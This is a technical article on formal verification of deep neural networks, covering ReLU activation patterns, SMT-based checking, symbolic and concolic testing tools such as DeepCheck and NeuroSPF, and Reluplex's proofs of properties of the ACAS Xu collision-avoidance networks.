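# Formal verification of deep neural networks in aviation: symbolic execution, SMT solving, property inference and repair

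## Neural networks, formal properties and the collision-avoidance example

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that hardware or software meets a stated requirement. Engineers first applied it to computer chips, communication protocols and conventional programs. More recently, researchers extended it to neural networks, and they tried many of the early methods on aircraft systems, especially a set of small networks for avoiding mid-air collisions.

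A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a training program sets by fitting the function to examples. Nobody writes the rules by which the trained network turns an input into an answer, so engineers cannot check those rules by reading them. Instead, they usually run the network on many inputs and look at the results.

For aircraft, such testing can be extensive and still leave gaps. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) tested their collision-avoidance networks in 10 million simulated encounters. Near mid-air collisions occurred at a rate of about 145 per million encounters, against 147 for the conventional system the networks were meant to replace. This is good evidence of average performance in the kinds of encounter the simulator generates, but distances, angles and speeds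 vary continuously, and a network can give a wrong answer for a small range of inputs that no simulated encounter covers. Julian and colleagues accepted that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and they proposed formal methods for that purpose. A developer who wants to certify a network for flight needs both kinds of evidence, since a proof that the network always alerts when another aircraft is close does not show how often collisions would occur.

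### What a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. Each hidden layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a constant (a weight), adds the products and another constant (a bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer computes weighted sums without applying a ReLU. In a classifier, each output is the score of one possible answer, or class, and the class with the highest score is normally the network's answer.

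*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) uses an example network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. All biases are zero, and the larger output determines the network's decision.

| Value | Formula | At (1, −1) | At (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N11 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 | 1 |
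| N12 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0 | 7 |
| N21 | ReLU(0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12) | 1 | 0 |
| N22 | ReLU(−0.5·N11 + 0.1·N12) | 0 | 0.2 |
| y1 | N21 − N22 | 1 | −0.2 |
| y2 | −N21 + N22 | −1 | 0.2 |

The input (1, −1) therefore gives the output (1, −1), and class 1 wins. At (4, 3), class 2 wins. At (2, 1), both second-layer neurons and both outputs are zero, so the classes tie.

A neuron is on when its output is above zero and off when its output is zero. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for that input. At (1, −1), N11 and N21 are on while N12 and N22 are off. Four neurons give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of on and off, but only six can occur in this network. For instance, no input turns on both N21 and N22.

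Patterns matter because a ReLU network is linear wherever the pattern stays the same. A neuron that is on hands its weighted sum to the next layer unchanged, and a neuron that is off contributes nothing, so the max operation disappears from the formulas. With the pattern found at (1, −1), the example collapses to

y1 = 0.5·(x1 − x2) and y2 = −0.5·(x1 − x2).

These two formulas hold for every input with that pattern, that is, whenever x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The first condition switches N11 on and the second switches N12 off. This also fixes which second-layer neurons are on, because the sum entering N21 is half of a positive number and the sum entering N22 is the negative of that half. Gopinath and colleagues prove the general statement by working through the layers in order. If a pattern fixes whether each neuron is on or off, each neuron's condition becomes a linear inequality on the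 inputs. Together, these inequalities define a convex region (one with flat sides and no dents) where the whole network equals a single linear function.

Standard linear-programming software can quickly analyze linear functions on convex regions, but the number of regions can be enormous. Each of the collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLU neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable activation patterns. Many of these cannot occur, as in the small example, but it is not known in advance which ones. Much of the research on verification looks for ways to avoid checking them one at a time.

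### Stating a property and searching for a violation

Most properties have the form "input condition implies output condition". In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) distinguish requirements that come from the application, such as giving sensible advice for a given position and speed of a nearby aircraft, from requirements that make sense for almost any network. The best-known general requirement is local robustness, which means that no input within a given distance of a chosen point changes the network's answer.

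In the small example, one might claim that class 1 wins for every input with 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0. That rectangle contains infinitely many points, so no program can try them all. A verifier instead searches for a violation, a point in the rectangle where y1 ≤ y2. It combines the network's equations, the limits on x1 and x2, and the negated claim y1 ≤ y2, and an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether all of these constraints can hold at once. If they can, the solver returns SAT, and the solution is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails. UNSAT means that no violation exists, so the property holds on the entire rectangle.

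This query is simple enough to solve by hand. Throughout the rectangle, x1 − x2 is at least 1 and x1 + x2 is never negative, so N11 equals x1 − x2 and N12 equals x1 + x2. The sum entering N21 is then 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2, which is at least 0.3. The sum entering N22 is −0.4·x1 + 0.6·x2, which is at most −0.4. So N21 is on, N22 is off, y1 is at least 0.3 and y2 is at most −0.3. No violation exists, so the answer is UNSAT.

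Raising the upper limit on x2 from 0 to 0.5 admits the point (1, 0.5). There, the sums entering N21 and N22 are −0.05 and −0.1, so both neurons are off and the outputs tie at zero. Class 1 no longer wins, so the answer is SAT with (1, 0.5) as a counterexample. The violations fill a triangle in one corner, covering 1/252 of the enlarged rectangle. A test of 100 random points would miss it about two times in three.

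A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can settle every query given enough time. Wu and colleagues note that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and for such problems every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Some tools therefore give up completeness and may return "unknown". Pasareanu, in *SafeDNN*, a NASA talk, reports a case where this helped. On a set of local-robustness queries, a sound but incomplete method returned "unknown" 3–5% of the time, while two slower tools ran out of time on 10–100% of the cases.

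Even a sound and complete verifier checks only the property it is given. If the input condition leaves out a dangerous situation, or the output condition is too weak, a correct UNSAT result does not show that the network is safe.

### ACAS Xu

The standard test case for these methods comes from ACAS X, a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Verification researchers study the part of ACAS Xu that advises the aircraft carrying it, the ownship, on turning when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. This advice depends on seven inputs.

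| Input | Meaning | Role in the neural-network version |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder, in feet | Network input |
| θ | Angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | Network input |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading | Network input |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship, in feet per second | Network input |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder, in feet per second | Network input |
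| τ | Seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation | Selects the network |
| a_prev | The previous advisory | Selects the network |

The system issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary. "Weak left" and "weak right" call for a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" call for a turn at 3 degrees per second.

In the conventional design, the advisory comes from a large lookup table. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities and each outcome has a penalty. They then used dynamic programming to compute the expected penalty of each advisory at every point on a grid of situations. In flight, the system finds the grid point nearest to the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

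The table of scores is too big for aircraft computers. According to Julian and colleagues, dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of data. Thinning the grid by a factor of 180 left 600 million numbers (five scores for each of 120 million states), which still took more than 2 gigabytes. They judged that a representation under 120 megabytes would suit older certified hardware.

To solve this, they trained a neural network to reproduce the table. Fitting the scores as closely as possible didn't work well, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. So they used an asymmetric penalty, which was heavier for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. In states that called for a turn, the network kept the table's choice 90–94% of the time with this penalty, compared with 72–74% with the ordinary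 one. This first network took up 2.4 megabytes and disagreed with the table in 2.02% of all states, but it took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues then split the table by its nine values of τ and five previous advisories and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one small network runs at a time, which brought the computing time slightly below that of the table.

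The 45 networks that became the benchmark differ in two details from the ones in that 2018 description. They have 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons, whereas Julian and colleagues describe layers of 45, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen rather than the one with the highest. Choosing the lowest makes sense if the scores are treated as costs, and an ACAS X engineer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation describes the lookup tables as "sets of costs". A property such as "the network never advises clear of conflict" therefore becomes "the clear-of-conflict score is never the lowest", the reverse of the small example above. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons, and takes up about 53 kilobytes.

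The networks may reproduce the table less faithfully than the 2% figure suggests. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the ACAS Xu tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the advisory is clear of conflict, but in only 57–70% of those where it is a turn. Since clear of conflict covers most of the grid, an average over all states hides this weakness. But part of the disagreement may come from a change in the tables. Boniol and colleagues used tables with ten values of τ and some 450 million states, while the table that Julian and colleagues compressed had nine values and 120 million states.

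The networks are early research prototypes, and the certified version of ACAS Xu still uses tables to make its decisions. RTCA, the American avionics standards body, issued the system's standard, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)*, in December 2020. In Europe, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists only the older TCAS II and the variants ACAS Xa and Xo, both for crewed aircraft, as mandated systems. A proof about the 45 networks therefore demonstrates a method on a realistic problem, but does not certify any system used on aircraft. The networks are useful as a benchmark because they are small enough for a solver to have a chance of verifying them, each input has a physical meaning, and an aviation expert can say what the right advice would be in a given situation. Reluplex, an SMT solver built for ReLU networks, made them well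 known in 2017.

### NASA's SafeDNN project

Several of the methods tried on these networks came from SafeDNN, a project of the Robust Software Engineering group at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Gopinath (2021), in *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks*, describes the project's aim as finding techniques to ensure that systems with deep neural networks are safe, robust and interpretable. Corina Pasareanu and Divya Gopinath worked on it with students and outside collaborators, including the Stanford and Hebrew University researchers involved in the parallel solving work.

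Pasareanu counts the size of networks and the lack of formal specifications among the main obstacles to verification. A network learns from examples, and often nobody has written down what it should do. These obstacles help explain the range of the project's work. It produced a way to divide one proof among many processors, as well as two tools: DeepSafe, which uses data to find regions where the answer should not change, and Prophecy, which extracts candidate properties from the activation patterns of a trained network. Another tool, NNrepair, uses a constraint solver to change a faulty network's weights.

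## Symbolic execution of an image classifier: DeepCheck

Symbolic execution dates from the 1970s and is used to analyse ordinary programs. It runs a program on symbols, such as x and y, that stand for any value, whereas a test uses particular values. *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) gives a one-line program as an example: if x > y, set z to x + 2; otherwise, set z to x·y. Suppose z must always end up greater than y.

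At the if-statement, the tool splits the run in two, adding the constraint x > y to the first branch and x ≤ y to the second. The constraints collected along a sequence of branches form its path condition. On the first path, z = x + 2 and x > y, so the requirement holds for every input that follows that path. On the second path, an SMT solver searches for values that satisfy x ≤ y and x·y ≤ y. It can return x = 0 and y = 0, which gives z = 0 and violates the requirement.

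The number of paths makes symbolic execution difficult. A program with n independent if-statements can have 2ⁿ paths, and a loop whose length depends on the input can add another with each repetition. According to *Symbolon* (2026), one such loop can quickly use up a tool's entire path budget.

Concolic testing (the name joins "concrete" and "symbolic") explores a program's paths one at a time. The tool runs the program on an ordinary input and records the constraint at each branch. It then negates one constraint, keeps those before it, and has the solver find an input that satisfies them all. Running the program on that input follows a new path, and the process repeats. This approach has uncovered defects in operating systems and network protocols, as *ConcoLixir* (2026) notes.

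### Turning a network into a program

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to image classifiers with a tool called DeepCheck. DeepCheck translates a neural network into a program with one if-statement per ReLU, which tests whether the weighted sum is above zero. This gives symbolic execution branches to follow, which a network normally lacks because it consists only of arithmetic. A path through this program corresponds to an activation pattern of the network, and the path condition describes the inputs that share the pattern.

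DeepCheck follows only the path that a chosen image takes, rather than exploring all paths. Even a single path was hard for standard tools. Gopinath and colleagues found that building one path condition could take considerable time, and that a condition with only one symbolic variable could be difficult for a modern solver. The constraints were simple in meaning but reached the solver as long nested expressions.

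To avoid this, DeepCheck simplifies the expressions while the program runs. For each neuron it keeps an array of coefficients, one per input, which records how the neuron's value depends on the inputs along the current path. The array for an input has a 1 in that input's position and zeros elsewhere. Whenever the program multiplies a value by a weight and adds it to a sum, it also multiplies the value's coefficients by that weight and adds them to the sum's coefficients. If the ReLU is off, the program resets the neuron's array to zero.

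In the example network from the previous section, the input (1, −1) gives these arrays:

| Value | Weighted sum | ReLU | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N11 | 2 | on | 1 | −1 |
| N12 | 0 | off | 0 | 0 |
| N21 | 1 | on | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| N22 | −1 | off | 0 | 0 |
| y1 | 1 | none | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| y2 | −1 | none | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The row for y1 gives the same formula as before, y1 = 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. In an image classifier, each output likewise becomes a weighted sum of the pixels, plus a constant if the network has biases.

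### Scoring the pixels

DeepCheck uses the coefficients of the winning output to rank the pixels by importance, with a choice of three scores:

- *co* is the coefficient itself, with its sign. A high value means that brightening the pixel would raise the winning score.
- *abs* is the size of the coefficient without its sign, so it measures how strongly a change in either direction would affect the score.
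- *coi* is the coefficient times the pixel's actual value, which is how much that pixel contributes to the score of this particular image.

At (1, −1), the *co* scores for class 1 are 0.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. The *coi* scores are both 0.5, since x2 has a negative coefficient and a negative value.

On a fixed path, a pixel's coefficient is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, so the coefficients together are the local gradient. Many attribution methods, which credit a network's answer to parts of its input, already use this gradient. *Abs* corresponds to a saliency map, and *coi* resembles the DeepLIFT method. *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a fuller account of DeepCheck, acknowledges that any gradient-based method could supply the ranking. DeepCheck uses the coefficients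 because symbolic execution produces them anyway.

A local gradient describes only the linear piece of the network that contains the image. Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the image, and this line may cross many pieces. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) computes that average with a tool that splits a network into its linear functions on a line or other low-dimensional slice of the input space.

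### Attacks on one or two pixels

The second use of the coefficients is to find adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change the network's answer. For a one-pixel attack, DeepCheck makes one pixel symbolic and fixes all the others at their original values. It then gives Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, three sets of constraints:

1. Every ReLU stays on or off as it was for the original image.
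2. Some other label gets a higher score than all the rest.
3. The pixel stays within the range of valid brightness values.

With one symbolic pixel p, each of these constraints is a linear inequality in p. A SAT result gives a brightness for p that changes the label, and UNSAT means that no brightness does so while the activation pattern stays the same. A two-pixel attack works the same way with two symbolic values.

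Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, followed by four layers of ten neurons each. The last layer gives a score for each digit. The network's accuracy was 92%, which is low for MNIST. They analysed ten training images, one of each digit.

The main example is an image of a 3. Only one of its 784 pixels allows a one-pixel attack, in which turning the pixel black makes the network classify the image as an 8. Checking the pixels in scanning order from the top left takes 346 tries to find it. The *coi* score ranks it 21st, while *co* ranks it 169th and *abs* 254th.

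Checking every pair of pixels would take about 307,000 queries, so DeepCheck searched for two-pixel attacks using only the 39 pixels with the highest *coi* scores. Of the 741 pairs these form, 93 gave an attack. In 38 of the 93, the pixel already found to work alone is paired with each of the other 38 pixels, and the solver can leave the second pixel unchanged. The other 55 are new attacks that require changing both pixels.

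The results for all ten images were:

| Digit | Pixels open to a one-pixel attack | Tries to the first, scanning order | Tries to the first, *coi* order | Two-pixel attacks | Two-pixel attacks using no pixel from column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 244 | 1 | 548 | 60 |
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 6 | 198 | 87 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 19 | 48 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 21 | 93 | 55 |
| 4 | 6 | 71 | 1 | 260 | 114 |
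| 5 | 36 | 103 | 1 | 463 | 100 |
| 6 | 1 | 486 | 2 | 287 | 186 |
| 7 | 47 | 156 | 1 | 651 | 75 |
| 8 | 2 | 211 | 19 | 111 | 36 |
| 9 | 3 | 240 | 13 | 171 | 96 |

Every image had at least one weak pixel. Across the ten images, the search took a total of 2,862 tries in scanning order, 766 with *abs*, 453 with *co* and 84 with *coi*. Part of this saving comes from the dataset, because MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black background. A scan from the corner starts with hundreds of unpromising pixels, while *coi* gives every black pixel a score of zero. A scan restricted to the digit would have been a stronger baseline.

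The 2019 work adds a test on text, which has no such background. The network classified 30-word extracts from film reviews as positive or negative with 76% accuracy. DeepCheck treated the numbers representing the most important words as symbolic, solved for new values, and substituted the nearest real words. It then ran the network again, because the substitution could undo the attack. In one negative review, replacing "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode" changed the network's classification to positive. Choosing words by importance led to a shorter attack than choosing them at random in 7 of 11 reviews, and a longer one in the other 4.

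### What happens on other paths

All of DeepCheck's solver queries require the altered image to keep the original's activation pattern. Gopinath and colleagues were surprised to find attacks under this restriction, since the altered image follows the same branches as one the network classifies correctly. They also wrote that if the solver finds no solution, this proves the network is robust to changes in the chosen inputs. However, the proof covers only changes that keep the activation pattern.

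The small network shows the difference. It assigns the input (1, −1) to class 1. Starting from that input, we fix x1 at 1 and make x2 symbolic. Staying on the same path requires 1 − x2 > 0 and 1 + x2 ≤ 0, so x2 can be at most −1. For the network to choose class 2, 0.5·x2 − 0.5 must exceed 0.5 − 0.5·x2, so x2 must be greater than 1. No value of x2 meets both conditions, so the solver returns UNSAT.

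If x2 is set to 2, N11 switches off and N12 becomes 3, which gives N21 = 0 and N22 = 0.3. The outputs are (−0.3, 0.3), so the network predicts class 2. Changing x2 alone can therefore flip the label, but only on a different path from the original input's. Failing to find an attack on the original path doesn't show whether one exists on other paths.

A concolic tester could find this attack by reversing the first branch, from x1 − x2 > 0 to x1 − x2 ≤ 0. With x1 fixed at 1, the solver can return x2 = 2. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first method of this kind at about the same time as DeepCheck. Its tool, DeepConcolic, picks a neuron that no test has yet switched on and finds a test that almost does. It keeps each ReLU in the earlier layers on or off as in that test, requires the chosen neuron to be on, and uses linear programming to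 find the nearest input that meets these constraints.

The aim is coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test turns on. DeepConcolic can also use stricter criteria, including one based on MC/DC, a measure from conventional software testing. This criterion requires a pair of tests in which a change in one neuron switches a neuron in the next layer on or off, while the others in its layer stay on or off as before. With a limit on how much any single pixel could change, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage on an MNIST network and 85.0% on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. DeepXplore, an earlier tool, reached about 81–83% on MNIST and 78–83% on CIFAR-10, but finished in seconds.

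High coverage did not reliably expose errors. Of the tests DeepConcolic generated for neuron coverage, 13.9% were adversarial on MNIST but only 0.8% on CIFAR-10. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* criticises concolic methods for relying on neuron activations, which capture little of a network's behaviour. For example, the altered image in a DeepCheck attack activates exactly the same neurons as the original, so it adds no neuron coverage and a tool guided by that measure would not target it.

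Another way to deal with the remaining paths is to measure how much of the input space they occupy. *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach with a tool called SpaceScanner. It runs the network on sample inputs, collects the different activation patterns, and computes the volume of the region that belongs to each pattern and output. If all inputs are equally likely, a region's share of the total volume is its probability. In the small network, the path taken at (1, −1) covers a quarter of any square centred on (0, 0). The network outputs class 1 throughout that quarter, and the other three quarters remain to be examined. SpaceScanner reports the percentage of the input space it has covered.

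Pasareanu says that when the group applied SpaceScanner to ACAS Xu, "clear of conflict" was highly robust to small input changes. "Weak left", "strong left" and "strong right" were more vulnerable. Random sampling gave similar estimates but missed some cases where the probability of a wrong answer was above zero.

### NeuroSPF and larger networks

DeepCheck needed its own machinery for symbolic execution. *NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) instead connects neural networks to Symbolic PathFinder, an established tool for Java programs. NeuroSPF translates a network built with the Keras library into Java, and the user marks certain values as symbolic. These can be inputs, to find attacks, or the network's own weights, to help repair the network.

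A demonstration on MNIST used one symbolic pixel and an assertion that fails if the image is classified as anything but 8. After 54 seconds, the tool found that raising the pixel from 0 to 218 (out of 255) changes the classification from 8 to 9. Symbolic PathFinder can follow both sides of a branch, so such a search can leave the original image's execution path.

NeuroSPF could also run a 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with 890,000 trainable parameters. This took 32 minutes, compared with 0.1 seconds in Keras, while Symbolic PathFinder without the new code for loading weights timed out after an hour. These times show only that NeuroSPF can execute a network of this size. The computation an analysis needs depends on how many values are symbolic and how many paths they create, and Usman and colleagues warn that making all the inputs symbolic "will likely not scale".

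General-purpose software verifiers have similar trouble with networks translated into C. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), they scale much worse than dedicated network verifiers and have sometimes returned incorrect results. Their one advantage is that they analyse the rounded arithmetic a computer performs, whereas the dedicated tools usually assume exact real numbers.

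The largest networks in this line of work so far have about 15 million parameters, compared with roughly 8,000 in DeepCheck's. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five CIFAR-10 classifiers: three small Transformers (the architecture behind modern language models), ResNet18 with 11.2 million parameters and VGG16 with 15.0 million. They kept the problem manageable by making only one of an image's 3,072 colour values symbolic. Unlike DeepCheck, their tool reverses branches to reach other paths. It starts with branches tied to the neurons that most influence the current answer, as estimated by the attribution method SHAP.

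Within 15 minutes per image, the tool changed the label in 300 of 500 cases, against 75 for a search that used only the network's outputs. On one of the Transformers, ordering the branches by importance raised successes from 56 to 60 out of 100 and cut the median time from 468 to 230 seconds. Trying random values on the same pixel worked only 1–5% of the time, so most of the success came from the solver rather than from choosing a good pixel. Hong and colleagues state that the tool is not a verifier. It replaces the exponentials inside a Transformer with fixed numbers, then checks each attack by running the original network, which rules out false attacks but cannot show that no attack exists.

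To prove a property, the tool would have to explore every path. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, attempted this on small networks that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant credit. The property they checked is that changing only a person's race, age or sex never changes the decision. Their tool, PyFair, joins two copies of the network that share all inputs except these attributes and searches for a case where the copies disagree.

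The underlying concolic tester found a fairness violation in 23 of 25 networks, compared with 19 for an existing fairness verifier. To test whether PyFair could also prove fairness, Huang and colleagues set every weight leading from the applicant's age to zero in five networks, so that age could not affect the output. PyFair proved two networks fair, one after 40 seconds and the other 2 seconds before the 30-minute limit. It ran out of time on the other three, although the zero weights alone are enough to prove them fair.

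## Proving properties of ACAS Xu with an SMT solver: Reluplex

Following a network's activation patterns one at a time soon takes too long, as PyFair's timeouts showed. Reluplex, an SMT solver that researchers at Stanford University wrote for ReLU networks, delays splitting each neuron into on and off cases for as long as possible, and many neurons never need to be split. In 2017, Reluplex proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than any network that earlier methods had verified.

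### Why general-purpose solvers stalled

SMT and linear-programming solvers handle linear constraints well. But each ReLU has two linear cases, on and off, and in the worst case the solvers have to check every combination. Even the earlier tools designed for neural networks had managed only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a time limit of four hours. Each query was whether a particular output could reach a particular value, and in every case it could. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, and two others, Yices and MathSAT, solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it needed case splits only for those five. Reluplex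 solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because the verification problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. Katz and colleagues show that it is also NP-hard, because a verifier could solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means determining whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

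They turn the formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output is the sum of these values over all n clauses, so it can reach n only if some input satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which no known method can do.

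One gap remains, because a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add neurons to exclude these values, but they still allow 0.5. A simple fix is to require ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), which is the distance of x from 0.5, to equal 0.5, so that x can only be 0 or 1.

### How Reluplex searches

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a solver can still perform well on the networks people build in practice. Reluplex (from "ReLU" and "simplex") extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming.

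Reluplex first represents each ReLU neuron by two variables. For neuron N12 in the small example network, these are b12, the weighted sum that enters the neuron, and f12, its output. The linear parts of the network become equations, such as b12 = x1 + x2 and b21 = 0.5·f11 − 0.2·f12. Reluplex keeps the ReLU conditions, f = ReLU(b), in a separate list.

The simplex algorithm holds a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their limits. At each step the algorithm picks a variable that is out of limits and moves it back, adjusting others to keep the equations true. If no other variable can be adjusted to allow this, the constraints have no solution. Reluplex also temporarily lets f differ from ReLU(b). Once all variables are within their limits, it picks a neuron where f and ReLU(b) differ and changes f or b to make them equal.

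Take the small network and the box 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0. The claim is that class 1 wins everywhere in the box, so the query asks whether y2 ≥ y1 is possible. Bound propagation gives these limits for the weighted sums:

| Weighted sum entering | Lower limit | Upper limit | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| N11 | 0.2 | 2 | on |
| N12 | −0.8 | 1 | undecided |
| N21 | −0.1 | 1 | undecided |
| N22 | −1 | 0 | off |

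With N22 at zero, y1 equals N21 and y2 equals −N21. A violation is therefore possible only if N21 is zero, which means b21 ≤ 0. The lower limit of −0.1 for b21 allows this, but it is too low because it combines the smallest value of N11, at (0.2, 0), with the largest value of N12, at (1, 0).

The solver now looks for a solution with b21 at most 0, ignoring the ReLU condition on N12. It can find x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0, b12 = 0.2 and f12 = 0.5, which make b21 equal 0. But ReLU(0.2) is 0.2, not 0.5, so this solution violates the ReLU condition. Lowering f12 to 0.2 raises b21 to 0.06, above its limit. Raising b12 to 0.5 instead raises x1 to 0.5 and b21 to 0.15. Either way, simplex has to change the variables again, and the next solution it finds also violates the ReLU condition.

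Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron and makes a case split when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Here it splits on N12:

- If N12 is off, f12 is 0, so b21 = 0.5·f11, which is at least 0.1.
- If N12 is on, f12 = x1 + x2, so b21 = 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2, which is at least 0.06.

Both cases contradict b21 ≤ 0. The answer is UNSAT, and class 1 wins throughout the box.

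Tightening the bounds during the search can make even this split unnecessary. If b21 ≤ 0, then 0.2·f12 must be at least 0.5·f11. Since f11 is at least 0.2, f12 is at least 0.5, so N12 has to be on in any violation and only the second case needs checking. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off. When a contradiction appears, Reluplex also identifies which split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

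### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu, φ1 to φ10, and checked each on the networks it applied to. The hours in the table are totals over the networks on which Reluplex finished.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the ownship | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, timeout on 4 | 109.6 |
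| φ2 | Same as φ1 | Clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23.0 |
| φ3 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 feet straight ahead, approaching | Never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| φ4 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 feet straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | Never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| φ5 | Intruder 250–400 feet away, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
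| φ6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| φ7 | Intruder anywhere within 60,760 feet, large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| φ8 | Intruder behind on a similar heading, large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| φ9 | Intruder 2,000–7,000 feet away, slightly to the right, previous advisory "weak right" | Strong left | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
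| φ10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away, on the left | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Counting each network separately, this makes 171 queries. Reluplex settled 166 of them in about ten days of computing. It needed only a tiny fraction as many case splits as the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. Proving φ3 on 42 networks took 52,080 splits, or roughly 1,240 per network.

Reluplex found an input that violated φ8, on which the network gave different advice from the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

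The 35 violations of φ2 are harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues decided afterwards that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rate clear of conflict worst even when the intruder is far away. The solver could show that the networks violated the property, but people had to decide whether the networks or the property was wrong.

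That judgement applies to the whole list, since no proof shows that these ten properties are enough. Each covers a limited set of situations. φ3 applies only when the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, in a band of distances 300 feet wide, and both aircraft are flying close to their top speeds. These ranges make up about one forty-millionth of the input space that φ7 covers. The region is small because it describes a particularly dangerous encounter, so its size is a poor measure of its importance. Still, φ3 doesn't constrain the advice for an intruder 1,900 feet ahead. The properties that cover wide ranges were also among the hardest to prove, and φ7, the widest, timed out.

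Writing a local robustness property doesn't require an aviation expert. Katz and colleagues picked five arbitrary inputs to one network and checked whether the advisory could change if every input value moved by up to δ, for five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. For three of the inputs, the advisory stayed the same at every δ. For the other two, Reluplex found a change at δ = 0.05 but proved that none exists at 0.025.

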